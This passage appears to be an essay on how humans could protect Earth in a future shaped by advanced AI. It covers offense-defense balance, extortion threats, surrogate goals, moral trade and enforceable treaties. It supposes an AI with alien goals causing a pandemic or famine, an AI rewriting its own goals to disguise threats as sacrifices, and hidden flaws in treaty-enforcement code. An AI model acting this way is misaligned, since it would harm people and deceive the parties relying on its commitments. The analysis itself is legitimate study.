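Carlsmith counts human frailty as one of several possible weaknesses in the strategy-stealing assumption, while Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, considers the assumption more or less false. People need food, health and a stable climate. An AI with alien goals could start a pandemic, cause a famine or even remove the oxygen from the air, and people couldn't do the same to the AI, even with loyal AI systems. People also quarrel, obey laws that the AI would ignore, and don't fully know what they want.

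Byrnes's argument applies even to people who don't love the biosphere for its own sake, because they still need breathable air. It is strongest while everyone lives on one planet. If people later lived in sealed habitats around many stars, a poisoned atmosphere on Earth would no longer threaten them all, though it would still destroy whatever they loved there.

Christiano himself replies that AIs have weak points too. For example, a single Dutch company, ASML, currently makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. If humans could do an AI as much harm as it could do them, the two threats would cancel out in Nash's formula. But this balance would probably shift in the AI's favour over time, because an AI can build more chip factories, while nobody can build another Earth with the same history.

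A better reply is that a majority can stop a threat instead of copying it. People with 99% of the world's resources can inspect, disarm and arrest those who hold the other 1%. This should work well against an attack that needs large factories or rare materials, but much less well against one that a small group can prepare in secret.

The forum post *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes two further difficulties. AI systems that defend people must obey laws that an attacker can ignore. And if an attacker can take over by winning in just one area, the defences in other areas may not matter. The post recommends many layers of imperfect protection but concludes that the balance between attack and defence remains uncertain.

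The owner of a single irreplaceable thing can lose it even if it is very well protected. If each attack has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a thousand attacks have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so the owner of one forest would probably lose it. An owner with a million star systems would lose one of them on average.

### Refusing to pay

The owner of a forest might deter threats to burn it by making it known that she never pays. An arsonist who wants money would then gain nothing from a threat and waste the effort of carrying it out. But once the arsonist is ready to start the fire, the owner would do better to pay, and the arsonist knows it. To make her refusal credible, she could hand the decision to an AI that she can't overrule. But the arsonist could also use an AI that can't back down, and if both do this, the forest burns even though neither wanted it to.

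Governments face this choice when terrorists kidnap their citizens, and the evidence on refusal is mixed. Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler estimated in 2016 that kidnappers' success in negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries. New America, a think tank, reported in 2017 that about four in five continental European hostages of jihadist groups had come home, compared with one in four Americans. European governments often paid ransoms, while the American government refused. Yet citizens of the paying countries didn't seem to be kidnapped disproportionately often.

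Refusing to give in to threats can deter an attacker only if the attacker knows who owns the hostage and chooses targets accordingly. Kidnappers often seize whichever foreigner they can reach, but an AI that planned to threaten a particular owner would presumably study her first, so a reputation for refusing might protect her better than it protects travellers. It would not protect her from an attacker who wanted the forest destroyed anyway.

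Tobias Baumann proposed another defence in 2018, the *surrogate goal*. The owner gives her AI an extra aim that nobody cares about, such as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere of one exact size. The AI treats a threat to make the sphere as seriously as a threat to burn the forest. An extortionist will threaten to make the sphere if that is easier than burning the forest. If negotiations then fail, the extortionist makes the sphere and the forest survives.

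The owner may still have to pay as much as before, but she no longer risks the forest when bargaining breaks down. The plan works only if the extortionist believes the AI would pay to prevent the sphere. The AI must also be no more willing to pay to prevent the sphere than to protect the forest, or the owner will attract threats that nobody would otherwise have made.

### Earth for one owner and the stars for another

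Owners who want different things can often protect a tied value with little sacrifice on either side. Suppose A gives 90 points to an intact Earth and 10 to owning all the stars within reach, while B gives 100 points to the stars and none to Earth. The points each owner gets from the stars are proportional to the number they own.

| Arrangement | A's fulfilment | B's fulfilment |
|---|---|---|
| They split everything in half, which ruins the biosphere | 5 | 50 |
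| A gets Earth and a fifth of the stars | 92 | 80 |
| A gets Earth and no stars | 90 | 100 |
| Earth is safe in any case, and they split the stars in half | 95 | 50 |

Both owners do far better if A takes Earth and a fifth of the stars than if they split everything in half. (The points compare outcomes for one owner at a time, so 92 for A and 80 for B doesn't mean A is better off than B.) If B's half of the planet heats up A's, A can't keep even half the biosphere intact, so an equal division destroys most of what A wanted and gives B very little in return.

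In *Moral Trade*, Ord compares such deals to two children swapping packed lunches because each prefers the other's. People with different moral views can trade in the same way. A vegetarian who gives nothing to the poor might start donating if a generous meat-eater gives up meat. Each then thinks the world is better, although they still disagree about which change mattered.

Sparing Earth could take as little as a billionth of all resources in the long run. A ten-millionth of a point would then be enough to compensate B, but A would give up every star she owned to save the planet. How much she gives up between those limits depends on what happens if they can't agree. If the law keeps B off Earth, A gets 95 points without giving up anything. If B is free to ruin the planet, A would accept a deal that gave her Earth and no stars.

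That deal would take A's share of the stars from a half to nothing, but her fulfilment would fall only from 95 to 90. Owners who also care a lot about the stars can lose more from threats. Someone who gave 50 points to Earth and 50 to the stars would have 75 if Earth were safe, but only 50 if B took every star in return for sparing Earth. This owner would still accept, because refusing would leave her with 25.

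The same payment can be a fair trade or extortion, depending on what B would have done if A had cared nothing about Earth. If B would have mined the planet anyway, A is paying B to give up the mining. But if B plans to ruin it only because A will pay to prevent that, A is rewarding a threat. Ord points out that moral trade requires trusting the other party about what they would otherwise have done, and trusting them to keep their side of the bargain.

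A could try to compensate B for real sacrifices and refuse threats, but B has a strong incentive to disguise threats as sacrifices. A sufficiently flexible AI might even change its own goals so that it really wanted to mine Earth, and then ask for compensation for leaving it alone. A could respond by basing her offer on what B wanted before it knew about her, if she could find that out.

People can compromise without all agreeing about ethics. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill suggest that the most likely route to a near-best future is for some people to reach the right moral view, or something near it, and then bargain with the rest.

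Moorhouse and MacAskill are much less hopeful if nobody prevents threats. According to their summary, Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, the future could then lose much of its value or even turn out worse than nothing. Threats do harm even when they succeed without violence, and those that people carry out produce the outcomes some group most wanted to avoid. They also worry that a majority might ban what a minority values most. In the example, B could hold a majority of votes and refuse to leave Earth alone, whatever it was offered.

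### When the other owner wants Earth too

The bargain was easy because B had no use for Earth. If B instead valued using Earth for industry at 40 points and the stars at 60, splitting both in half would still give it 50 points. B would then spare Earth only in return for at least five-sixths of the stars, leaving A at most a sixth. If B valued Earth at 60 points and the stars at 40, no such deal would be possible, because even all the stars would be worth less to B than half of each.

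This matters most while industry is still on Earth. Once both owners had moved their industry into space, B would have little reason to want the planet, but the biosphere might not survive that long. A's best hope may be to offer B a larger share of the stars later if B spares Earth now. B would then have to trust A to keep the bargain.

Others may care about what happens on Earth for moral reasons. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a hypothetical conflict between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild nature, and animal welfarists, who are troubled by how much wild animals suffer. If each side had an even chance of winning a fight and taking everything, each should prefer any settlement that gave it more than half of what it wanted. They might agree to keep the forests and rivers but treat animals for parasites and painful diseases. An ecologist who values nature because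 nobody manages it would gain less from such a deal and might prefer to risk a fight.

A has even less room to bargain with a rival who wants Earth destroyed for its own sake. If the rival also wants stars, A can still try offering it some in exchange for sparing Earth, as with B's factories. But no offer would satisfy a pure Locust, so the only way to protect Earth from one is to keep it from reaching Earth or to stop anyone from creating it.

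### Promises that outlast a change in power

Even two willing parties may fail to reach a bargain, because neither can be sure the other will keep it. Assadi describes two countries that agree the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could avoid the war by giving the first country 60% of the disputed resources. But this would make it stronger, and it could then demand more. The second country may prefer to fight while its chances are still 40%.

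A faces the same danger if she takes Earth and a fifth of the stars. B begins with four times as many stars and could return after a million years to demand A's as well. By then A may be too weak to resist, and B can still threaten Earth.

Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed that countries joining an environmental treaty should deposit large sums in advance and lose them if they break the treaty. Assadi suggests that peace treaties could work the same way. In the example, a deposit worth a ten-millionth of a point might be enough to stop B from using Earth for industry. But it would do almost nothing to stop B from threatening Earth to obtain A's fifth of the stars, which are worth 20 points to B. To deter such threats, a deposit that B lost whenever it made one would have to be worth more than 20 points, or over a quarter of everything B had gained.

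Somebody would have to hold the deposit and be able to keep B from getting it. Assadi discusses a suggestion by Bostrom and Shulman that rivals could jointly build "treaty bots", machines designed to enforce an agreement even if one side later wants to break it. Each side would have to check that the other hadn't hidden a flaw in the design.

That may be very difficult. Entrants in the 2015 Underhanded C Contest had to write code that cheated but looked harmless to expert reviewers. The code was for an imaginary treaty under which two countries inspected each other's nuclear warheads before dismantling them. The winning program changed how much of the measurement it analysed, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country using it could have got credit for dismantling fakes.

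Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid such problems by reading one another's code and altering themselves so that they can't break a promise. Assadi isn't convinced. If future systems resemble today's neural networks, they may find one another's code almost as hard to read as we find our brains, and technology might improve deception as much as inspection.

A could rely less on trust by making B's gains depend on its continued good behaviour. She might hand over one per cent of the stars every thousand years for as long as Earth remained intact, rather than thirty per cent at once. B would have something to lose until the last transfer. But B would have to believe that she would keep handing over stars, and she would have to remain strong enough to stop B from taking the rest.

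### Who would protect the agreement

Any of Assadi's three conditions for escaping competitive pressure (a world government, strong coordination or an advantage for defenders) could also protect such a bargain. People who think competition will prevail without any of these can estimate its chances by multiplying. If the chance of no world government is 70%, the chance of no strong coordination in that case is 60%, and the chance of no lasting advantage for defenders in that case is 50%, competition has at least a 21% chance of determining the future. (These percentages are invented, and Assadi doesn't defend any particular ones.)

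A world government would have the most power to protect Earth and could do the most harm if it went wrong. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who feared that a global totalitarian state could stagnate indefinitely because it would have no rivals to fall behind and its people would have no freer country to compare it with. A world government would also have to last, because if it protected Earth for a million years and then broke up, the planet would still face competition for most of the time it could support life.

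Small groups can coordinate without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, divided their waters into numbered places and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one place along every day, so everyone got a turn at the best spots, and the fishers themselves watched for cheating. Assadi borrows this example from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. The fishers could all see one another and expected to fish again the next day. Owners separated by millions of light years would have much more trouble noticing a violation in time.

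Antarctica is a closer precedent for setting a whole region aside. A 1991 protocol bans mining there, except for scientific research, and from 2048 any of its main parties can call for a review. The ban has held, but nobody has yet had a strong commercial reason to break it. A similar treaty for Earth would have to hold while every party still had its factories on the planet.

Protection would require the least political control if defenders had a natural advantage. Assadi mentions the people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, who could go on hunting and gathering because farmers had no ships that could reach them. The sea protected their way of life without any treaty until navigation improved. Distance might similarly protect a galaxy, but it can't protect Earth from someone who is already here. Earth's owner also can't scatter into billions of moving habitats, like the civilisation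 in Wiblin's account, because the owner wants to defend the planet itself.

Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of control over competition, particularly to exclude Locusts, and is frightened by what that might involve. Authorities might forbid people to create minds with certain values, or limit reproduction, technology, weapons and settlement in space. He compares this to Cronus, the Greek god who ate his children because of a prophecy that one would overthrow him. The controls might also fail, because whoever ran them would have to foresee new rivals and prevent conflict among themselves while leaving people free to learn and change their minds.

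An audience member suggested to Carlsmith that every kind of value be allowed except the Locusts'. He agreed that a narrow ban would make the problem easier, but said one would still have to check all the other ways good values could lose. An agreement covering only Earth could be even narrower. It would have to keep heavy industry, weapons and waste heat away from Earth, but could leave owners free to compete everywhere else.

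Even so, any force strong enough to protect Earth from everyone else could also threaten to harm it. A would be safer if several powers shared the job, so that no single one could demand her stars. She would also have more reason to trust guards who still lived on Earth with their families, since they couldn't ruin it without ruining their own home.
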